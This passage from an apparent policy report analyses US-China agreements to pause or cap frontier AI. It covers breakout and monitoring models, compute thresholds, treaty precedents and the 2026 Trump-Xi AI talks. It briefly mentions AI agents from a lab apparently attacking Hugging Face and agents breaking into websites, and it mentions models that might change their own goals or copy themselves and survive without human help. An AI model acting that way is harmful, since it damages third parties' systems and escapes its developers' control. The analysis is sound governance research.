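m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

With the values above, T − R is 2.2 and C − R is 1.5. The logarithm of 2.2 ÷ 1.5 is 0.383, and dividing it by 12 gives about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, a violation would last 31 months on average before the monitors found it. The chance of finding it within the 12-month window is only 32 percent, but that is enough to deter a breakout because its expected value would be 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement.

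Both countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. A shared pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of one finding a month would cost each country 27. The highest rate they would pay for is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Monitoring at that rate can deter a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

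### Why the window shrinks

Countries can keep building data centers during a pause in research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A breakout that starts a year into the pause therefore has four times the compute and twice the research speed of one that starts on the first day. The gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed, so an observer comparing them would see no warning.

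| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after month 18.9. Enough monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost the countries more than they gain from the pause. A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 neither would pay for enough monitoring.

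A fixed deadline for detection would fail even sooner. If inspectors had ten months to find a violation, that would be soon enough at the start of the pause. But a follower that broke the agreement in month 12 would overtake the leader 8.6 months later, before the deadline. Gan suggests shortening the deadline over time or having both countries restart earlier.

### What would make the agreement last longer?

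Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
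| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

If monitoring costs half as much, the model stops applying at month 31.8. This is because a breakout that began after that could not catch up before the leader restarted at the end of the planned 36-month pause.

The rows on restarting show that a two-month delay between a finding and an effective response would shorten the agreement by eight months. In practice, governments would also need time to confirm a suspicion before acting on it, and a full investigation could take the weeks or months that METR estimated.

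Equal safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10 percent risk in the example raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries would then pay for more monitoring and have less reason to break out, so a window of 5.4 months would be long enough. The benefit would remain unless checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

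The last row matters most for two countries at similar levels. A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Even if it started six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would let two such countries start an agreement.

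If the countries' models were equally capable, a secret advance would put the violator ahead immediately. In Gan's analysis, whether the agreement works depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead requires as much progress as a country makes in its first 12 months at full speed, the agreement works until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, it never works.

### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

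At the minimum rate of monitoring, 68 percent of breakouts would succeed. The agreement holds only because a country that made the calculation assumed in the model would not attempt one. A government that wanted control more than assumed, or that overestimated its secrecy, might try anyway and would probably succeed.

Preventing breakouts takes much more monitoring than deterring them. To keep the share that succeed below β, the rate of findings must be at least ln(1 ÷ β) ÷ w. For a limit of 10 percent and a 12-month window, that is 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the rate needed for deterrence and more than three times what the two countries would pay for. Even with the most monitoring they would pay for, about half of all breakouts at the start of the pause would succeed.

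The IAEA, in its 2001 glossary, treats a 90 percent chance of finding a given amount of missing material through accounting as high and a 20 percent chance as low. In Gan's example, a 90 percent chance of timely detection would stop most breakouts, but a 20 percent chance wouldn't deter an attempt, because breaking out would be worth about 2.8. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", which is a good reason not to design a treaty around the 32 percent figure.

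The choice between deterrence and prevention depends on how much harm a single successful violation would do. Deterrence might be enough if a violation would give a rival a few months of commercial advantage. If the agreement exists because one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, governments would want something much closer to prevention.

### What the model leaves out

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The dates therefore illustrate how these factors interact and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

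Other assumptions about risk give very different dates. In a separate simulation of AI development in the paper, a race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time, while a full 36-month pause does so only 2.3 percent of the time. At those odds, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so it couldn't credibly threaten to restart. The agreement works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, until month 10.4. In a milder simulation, where a race leads to catastrophe 28 percent of the time, pausing has so little advantage over racing that the agreement fails almost at once.

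The model leaves out false alarms, which would restart the race for no reason and so make the pause less valuable. If the chance of a false alarm were 5 percent, the usual upper limit in the nuclear agency's accounting tests, keeping the agreement would be worth 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 1.0, or about 2.43. The chance of timely detection needed for deterrence would rise from 32 to about 35 percent, and the countries would not be willing to pay for as much monitoring.

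The price of 27 covers only resources, not what a country loses when foreign inspectors learn its secrets. Coe and Vaynman consider that loss the main obstacle to arms control. If each country valued it at 0.5, it would have only 1.0 left to spend on monitoring and would need a window of about 10.3 months. The agreement would therefore fail just before month 6 instead of after month 18.

Overtaking the leader also might not be decisive. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day passes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The breakout would therefore benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead, for example to sabotage the leader's labs.

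### Would a small secret project catch up?

Earlier researchers made parts of this argument. According to Gan, game theorists were modelling the timing of inspections in the 1990s, and Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that new technology can make deterrence temporary. Gan adds a link between the time left to respond and how much monitoring a country would pay for.

Supporters of Plan A are less worried about secret projects. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that states could declare. They also report that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared projects.

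This violation differs from the one in Gan's main example, where the follower breaks out with its whole programme. A project with 1 percent of the follower's compute would do its own research at a tenth of the speed. At that speed, the paper's equation gives a catch-up time of about 25 months at the start of the pause, roughly double the original figure. The project would fall far behind a leader that kept working, but it would eventually pass one that had paused.

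The 25 months may be too short, because the follower in the model absorbs the leader's knowledge without using any compute. A real project with few chips would have trouble testing and applying what it learned. The longer window halves the detection rate needed for deterrence, but a smaller project reduces the traces that might expose it by much more than half, so a verifier with twice as long to look could still be less likely to find it.

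Diffusion also creates a problem for whole-lab inspection. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. By the same equation, doubling the rate would shorten it to about nine months. Inspectors who brought home what they read in the leading country's labs would speed up diffusion, so they might detect a breakout sooner but leave their hosts less time to respond.

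### Would capping compute stop the clock?

The window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so an agreement could limit compute as well as research. Gan doesn't report a case with no growth, but setting growth to zero in the paper's equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months for the whole pause. The countries could then keep monitoring at the same level, as long as the costs and values in the example didn't change.

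Slower growth in compute would also help. A rough calculation suggests that if compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the example agreement would work until its scheduled end was too close for a new breakout to succeed. Destroying chips would go further. Compute doubles every six months in the main example, so scrapping half of it would undo six months of growth.

A cap on total compute would be much harder to promise than a cap on training runs. In a breakout, a country could also use data centers that serve ordinary customers, so the two governments would have to limit those too. They would have to set the cap in operations per second rather than number of chips, because replacing old chips with the same number of newer ones would add computing power. They would also need reliable figures for chip production inside China, which foreign sales records don't provide.

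Even with a perfect cap on compute, the time available to find a violation might still shrink, though more slowly. In the model, a secret programme launched later in the pause is faster only because it has more compute. But a government could secretly continue the small experiments that many new methods start from. If it found a training method that needed half as much compute, a breakout would speed up as much as if it had twice the chips.

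## Can treaty-making keep pace with AI progress?

A training method that needs half as much compute weakens a compute threshold, whether a secret project finds the method or an open lab publishes it. Governments would have to agree on limits before they went out of date, and then keep revising them for as long as the agreement lasted.

### How long eight treaties took

The table counts from the opening of formal talks, and for some treaties that date is a matter of judgment. For example, governments had discussed chemical weapons in Geneva for more than a decade before they set up a working group in 1980.

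| Treaty | Talks began | Signing | Entry into force | Years in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1.8 |
| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that destroy ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.1 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | December 2008 | August 2010 | 3.4 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.5 |
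| Limited Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 8.4 |
| START | 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | About 12 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Nearly 33 so far |

The median for the seven that took effect is six and a half years.

### What made some of them fast

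The United States and Russia negotiated New START quickly because they already had agreed definitions and 15 years of practice at inspecting each other under START. They also had a deadline, because START was due to expire on 5 December 2009. They opened formal talks in Rome that April, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, but didn't finish in time. After START expired, neither side had inspection rights for 14 months, until New START took effect.

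Talks on the 1963 test ban lasted eight years, a delay that National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* attributes to the technical problems of verification and to deep differences between East and West. The final meetings in Moscow produced a text in ten days, from 15 to 25 July 1963, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The negotiators succeeded because they left out underground tests, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, so the Soviet Union no longer had to admit inspectors. Testing continued underground, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. An AI treaty that covered only very large training runs would be easier to conclude for the same reason, but it would also leave out the work that is hardest to see.

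The Montreal Protocol grew out of a convention that governments signed in Vienna in 1985. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they expected to find substitutes. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it could take effect with only eleven ratifications if those countries accounted for two thirds of world consumption.

Outside events delayed START. The Soviet Union broke off the talks in November 1983 and ceased to exist five months after signing the treaty. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, says that settling who inherited the Soviet weapons contributed to the three-year wait for entry into force. START II, signed in 1993, never took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. The comprehensive test ban cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them, including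 the United States and China, have not.

For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other specialists and closely studied ten treaties. Most treaties drew on years or decades of technical work done before a political opening came. Overlap between civilian and military uses was the factor most closely linked with failure. Verification made negotiations less likely to succeed but made the finished treaty more effective.

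By these standards, an AI agreement between the United States and China would probably take a long time. Only two states would have to agree, which would help. But they have no earlier inspection system to build on, banks and armies use the same models, and neither government would trust an agreement it couldn't verify.

Larger groups can move faster if they set a deadline and allow voting. Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* how the states behind the cluster munitions treaty gave themselves two years and removed any single country's veto. By their count, 111 states joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, so an AI treaty made this way might be finished quickly but leave out the countries with the leading labs.

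### Signed but not ratified

A state that signs a treaty usually isn't bound by it until its own institutions ratify it. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, uses the Uppsala database to examine why some states sign treaties but don't ratify them. Among the treaties with the largest gaps between signature and ratification were the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 28 percent of signatories had not ratified, and the Arms Trade Treaty, with 25 percent. The paper also quotes newer United Nations counts, which lower these figures to about 22 and 17 percent.

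None of the treaty design features tested had a statistically significant effect on the gap. These features were the number of verification mechanisms, the provisions for disputes, and whether the treaty was between two states or many. If anything, treaties with more verification had a slightly smaller gap.

This is compatible with Bennett's finding that verification makes treaties harder to conclude. The database contains only completed agreements, so it leaves out drafts that failed over inspections, such as the 2001 protocol on biological weapons. Once governments have accepted inspectors, ratification may be no harder than for any other treaty.

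Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains most of the gap, though they base this on individual cases and earlier research, not on the database. A US treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and in 1999 fewer than half of senators voted for the comprehensive test ban. They think China's delays come more from strategic calculation and from bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. A long wait also makes it more likely that the government will change before ratification.

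### How much AI changes in the meantime

METR tracks AI progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are somewhat slower, at about four months in both the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The seven-month figure in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reflects an older trend.

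New START took 21 months from the first formal talks to entry into force. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 40-fold in that time, from one hour to a full working week. The trend may not hold, and even today's capability is hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that current tests are unreliable above 16 hours, a level one Anthropic model had already reached.

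The increasing length of tasks that AI systems can complete suggests that the risks may change during negotiations. For a compute threshold, training efficiency matters more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A cap would stop that growth, but developers would still learn to do more with the compute they were allowed.

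### How a compute threshold wears away

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because a run of that size can produce a dangerous capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer needs:

10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

If the compute needed to produce a dangerous capability starts at the legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and falls threefold each year, it will be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. A developer could then produce the capability legally with a ninth of the permitted compute. Governments would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to restore the original protection.

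A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance is near the middle of several estimates, but they differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which equals a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8 to 6.3). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about sixfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range from threefold to 60-fold.

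The last column below shows when a developer could train the same capability within a year on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves outside monitored facilities.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.5 |

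Governments could take their time revising the treaty if AI progressed at the slowest rate, but at the fastest rate, even a threshold negotiated as quickly as New START would be useless before it took effect.

A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe the change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points to evidence that most efficiency gains have come in very large training runs. A method that saves a lot of compute in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP might save little on 16 chips, which would make the last column too pessimistic. But the paper also suggests that developers may have found such methods because they kept building larger models. If a treaty stopped them from doing that, they might look for methods that work better at small scale.

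The effect may also depend on the skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six tests. It estimated the best score that developers could expect for a given amount of initial training compute. On four tests, estimates from older models still fitted newer ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the score for the same compute kept rising. The mathematical result probably matters more than the other four for a treaty aimed at models that can do AI research, since AI research and mathematics draw on similar skills.

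It is therefore reasonable to plan for a threefold fall each year, but negotiators shouldn't build a treaty that works only if that estimate is right. Restrictions on research could slow the fall, and regular tests of new models would show its actual rate.

### A short treaty with technical annexes

Negotiators can put the lasting obligations in a short main text and the details in annexes that are easier to change. New START had sixteen articles, followed by a protocol in ten parts and three annexes on inspections, notifications and missile test data. The main text of an AI treaty could oblige both states to respect a compute threshold, and an annex could set out the threshold's value, the list of chips and the inspection procedures.

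The Vienna Convention on ozone went further and postponed all binding limits. Its members first agreed to cooperate on research, then set limits in Montreal two years later. The 1992 framework convention on climate change was less successful. Its first binding emissions targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

A delay of that kind would do more harm in AI, so Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes that the limits apply from the start. The parties would use the first years to work out when they could safely relax them. The drawback is that the hardest bargaining comes first.

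### Changes that bind without new ratification

Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its lists without ratifying anything new. They try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. A change normally binds every member six months after formal notice. In 1987 the members agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. By 1992 they had agreed to end most of that use in developed countries by 1996.

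This shortcut doesn't cover new chemicals. HFCs had replaced some of the banned substances, but they warm the climate. When governments decided in 2016 to limit them, they needed a formal amendment, which the US Senate approved six years later. A similar clause in an AI treaty could let governments lower a threshold for training, but not extend the treaty to inference.

Even a simplified procedure can be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members update its lists of chemicals without a full amendment. They first did so after the March 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, and the new entries took effect in June 2020. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would fall about twelvefold over those 27 months.

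A two-thirds vote is meaningless in a treaty between two states, and neither the United States nor China would let the other change the limits alone. They could instead agree in advance to cut the threshold threefold every year unless both decided otherwise. But if the threshold needed to fall only 1.8-fold a year, a 19-fold cut would be enough over five years. The automatic cuts would lower it 243-fold, which would ban a great deal of harmless work.

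### Standing commissions

A permanent commission lets the parties settle technical questions as they come up. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year. It could resolve compliance disputes, deal with new kinds of weapons and agree on further measures to make the treaty work better. The two sides could also use it to change technical parts of the protocol that didn't affect their basic rights and duties.

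Lowering a compute threshold would affect those duties, so an AI commission would need more power than this one had. It might decide how to count a new type of chip, or whether a new training method falls under the treaty. A commission also stops working when one side refuses to attend. Russia called off a meeting planned for Cairo in late 2022, and this commission never met again.

### Executive agreements

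An American president can conclude some agreements without the Senate. Doing so for New START would have saved up to ten months between signature and entry into force. The 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme did not go through Senate ratification, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that its negotiators designed it as a political agreement to avoid that step. Negotiations still took about 20 months after an interim deal, and President Trump withdrew less than three years after the final deal.

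Congress can also approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses. It approved the 1972 Interim Agreement on missiles this way. That agreement, part of the first strategic arms limitation talks, took effect a little over four months after signature.

A later president can withdraw from a ratified treaty, as President George W. Bush did with the 1972 treaty on missile defence. An executive agreement might therefore be almost as durable as a treaty. Its larger weakness for AI is that Congress would still have to pass a law to let inspectors into private labs.

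### Expiry and exit clauses

An expiry date forces the parties to negotiate again. Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't accept them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

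Finke found no earlier treaty that specified when its purpose would be achieved. He considers several tests for an AI treaty, including approval by a council of experts and a long period without serious incidents. But governments might disagree with the experts, and someone could cause an incident to keep the limits in place. Finke therefore wants governments to have the final say on the conditions. Their choice would be less scientific, but they would be more likely to respect it.

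With a fixed end date, developers could also buy chips and plan training runs for the day after the treaty ends, and lobby against renewal. Governments can also leave renewal very late. In 2021 the extension of New START took effect two days before the treaty was due to expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022). The treaty expired five years later without a successor. Finke's five-year term is also much longer than the 19 months for which the pause in Gan's main example remains worthwhile.

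An exit clause lets a state leave a treaty early. The 1963 test ban allows this on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered a country's supreme interests. Finke suggests four months for AI, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. But a member could secretly prepare its own sites and give notice only when they were nearly finished, leaving the others much less time than the notice period is meant to provide.

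North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. That would be risky, since a government with no legal way out may cheat instead. Japan had to give two years' notice when it decided to leave the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, so its rivals had warning.

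### Verification tools built before the treaty

Engineers can build equipment to monitor a treaty before the treaty exists. In 1976, an international group of scientists started designing a seismic network for a nuclear test ban, 18 years before governments began negotiating the comprehensive treaty. The network now has about 300 working stations and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, although the treaty has never taken effect. Bennett's interviewees credited the verification system with much of the strength of the norm against testing.

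No country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, and the monitoring network can't fully make up for that. The United States has accused Russia and China of very small nuclear tests that the network's stations alone could neither confirm nor rule out.

For AI, building verification equipment early would save more time than speeding up the Senate's procedure. Ansari estimates that chips that securely count their own operations would not be widespread before 2032, even if work began now. A treaty as quick as New START would take effect about four years before the chips were ready, and in the meantime inspectors would have to rely mainly on chip counts and shutdowns.

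### Could governments wait too long?

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argues in his August 2026 paper that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers a refusal to accept inspections reversible, because leaders can change their minds. He considers five others almost impossible to reverse: continued gains in efficiency, new methods that need less training compute, and the creation, public release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

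The danger Barnett describes arises because training a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it afterward. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters as well as large data centers. Deleting the model wouldn't be enough, because developers make many copies of it during training. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could automate enough AI research to produce a more harmful successor, so a dangerous model might exist before any model could cause a disaster by itself.

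No one knows exactly where that point lies, so Barnett advises governments to prepare now. He wants them to track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring equipment, require AI companies to report what their models can do, and start sharing information with rivals. None of this would stop AI development, and he expects the cost to be fairly small.

The argument is persuasive about models that cannot be recalled. It is weaker as a guide to timing, because a warning that the point of no return may be near applies equally well in any year. The efficiency estimates Barnett cites don't settle the timing either, because in the table above they imply that 16 chips could train today's 10²⁶-FLOP capability in either five and a half years or a year and a half.

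### Could early rules limit the wrong thing?

Governments that act early may limit something that turns out to matter less than they thought. The 1972 missile agreement froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew while they kept to the limits.

Compute thresholds have had a similar problem. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Fifteen months later DeepSeek released R1, which took about a twenty-fifth of that amount and, in the company's own tests, matched OpenAI's leading public reasoning model on several problems in mathematics and programming. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well, and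 heavier use of inference weakens that relationship further.

A poor rule can also be hard to replace. Companies design products around it, inspectors learn to check it, and politicians may believe they have dealt with the danger. An agreement that took years to ratify might use up the political support needed for a better one.

Finke considers an adjustable compute cap more promising than a limit on what models can do, such as a ban on any that can copy themselves and survive without human help. He accepts that compute is only a proxy for such abilities, but prefers it because nobody has yet defined them in a way that would stop a developer from evading the ban.

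Hooker's objection applies more to fixed limits than to most of the preparations Barnett recommends. Records of who owns which chips would help enforce many different rules, and governments can start collecting them without deciding on a threshold. The records would be far less useful if a few chips became enough to train a dangerous model. Early preparation can make an agreement possible for some years, but chip records won't keep it verifiable indefinitely if training keeps getting more efficient.

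## Would the United States and China accept inspection?

Chip records and monitoring equipment help only once governments have agreed on something to verify. The American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, and their governments discussed AI around all three meetings. None of the AI arrangements they announced limits development or lets either country inspect the other's labs.

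### Beijing in May

President Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful AI models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He doubted the talks would be happening if China were leading in AI. He also said the United States would build its own practices and values into the guardrails and then spread them worldwide.

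A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited Trump's visit to Beijing with bringing AI into more practical strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the newly announced channels would achieve.

### Washington in September

The two governments held their first AI session of the year during trade talks in the United States, shortly before the September summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News of Taiwan reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but there was no follow-up to that meeting.

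Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September produced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the two sides agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless here, but a treaty would need the same definition of a training run in both languages.

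Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into a website in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events.

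The incident channel could still raise the question of verification. If agents from an American lab broke into a Chinese power company and Washington called it an accident, Beijing would want proof. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not making a deliberate attack. The best evidence would probably be the agents' transcripts and the lab's internal messages, which a treaty inspector would also ask to see.

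A warning might also come late, because a government can't report an incident its companies haven't noticed. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

People close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been short in September and that the two sides would take up specifics in November, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It listed three subjects:

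1. A shared way to grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control over a model.
2. Rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if a side fails to report one.
3. A larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI.

The second subject comes closest to verification, because a penalty for failing to report would mean little unless each side could discover incidents that the other had kept secret.

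### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed that guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis, according to a Reuters report in HuffPost Greece. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. The next day he told reporters, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." The White House did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report on KJZZ.

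Bessent said both presidents had agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry was less specific. It said the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but it mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

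Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi* reported. The new understanding covers more operations and would be very hard to verify. An officer who approves each target within a second is technically involved, but an inspector without access to the army's command systems could hardly judge whether the approval meant anything.

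| Arrangement | What the governments have announced | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | They will tell each other about AI incidents | Which incidents, how soon and with what evidence |
| Dialogue | They will exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether it should lead to any rules |
| Military decisions | Bessent says humans must be involved in major operations | What counts as involvement, and how anyone would check |
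| Guardrails | Trump says the two countries will create some together | The content, the timetable and whether they would bind anyone |

The governments planned the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News, but neither appears to have announced any results. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would a hotline lead to limits?

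Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree on limits for long-range missiles until 1972. By then both could count launchers by satellite. The hotline may have made an accidental war less likely, but it was not a means of verifying the limits.

China has also cut off communication during disputes. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. If an AI agreement depended on regular visits, a quarrel over Taiwan could leave each side unable to see what the other was doing.

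Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the present relationship allows, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times. But he also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead.

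### What China says it wants

Chinese officials support international rules in principle but object to rules that Washington writes. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, his colleague Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of all humanity and said countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, Jiemian News reported.

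Chip restrictions are Beijing's most concrete complaint. Guo called them "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. In an editorial, China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China.

Several prominent Chinese scholars also reject a general slowdown. *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, summarised remarks they made in Hong Kong in early December, soon after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had again called for caution. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or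 change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports but keeps advancing. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI systems had already begun to improve themselves but did not think slowing development was the right response.

These positions leave some room for verification. Gong's compulsory reports would give the incident channel information to pass on. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent similarly hopes the governments will share methods for testing models before release. Gao's proposal would be harder to verify than a compute threshold, because inspectors would have to predict how a model might behave instead of counting the chips that trained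 it.

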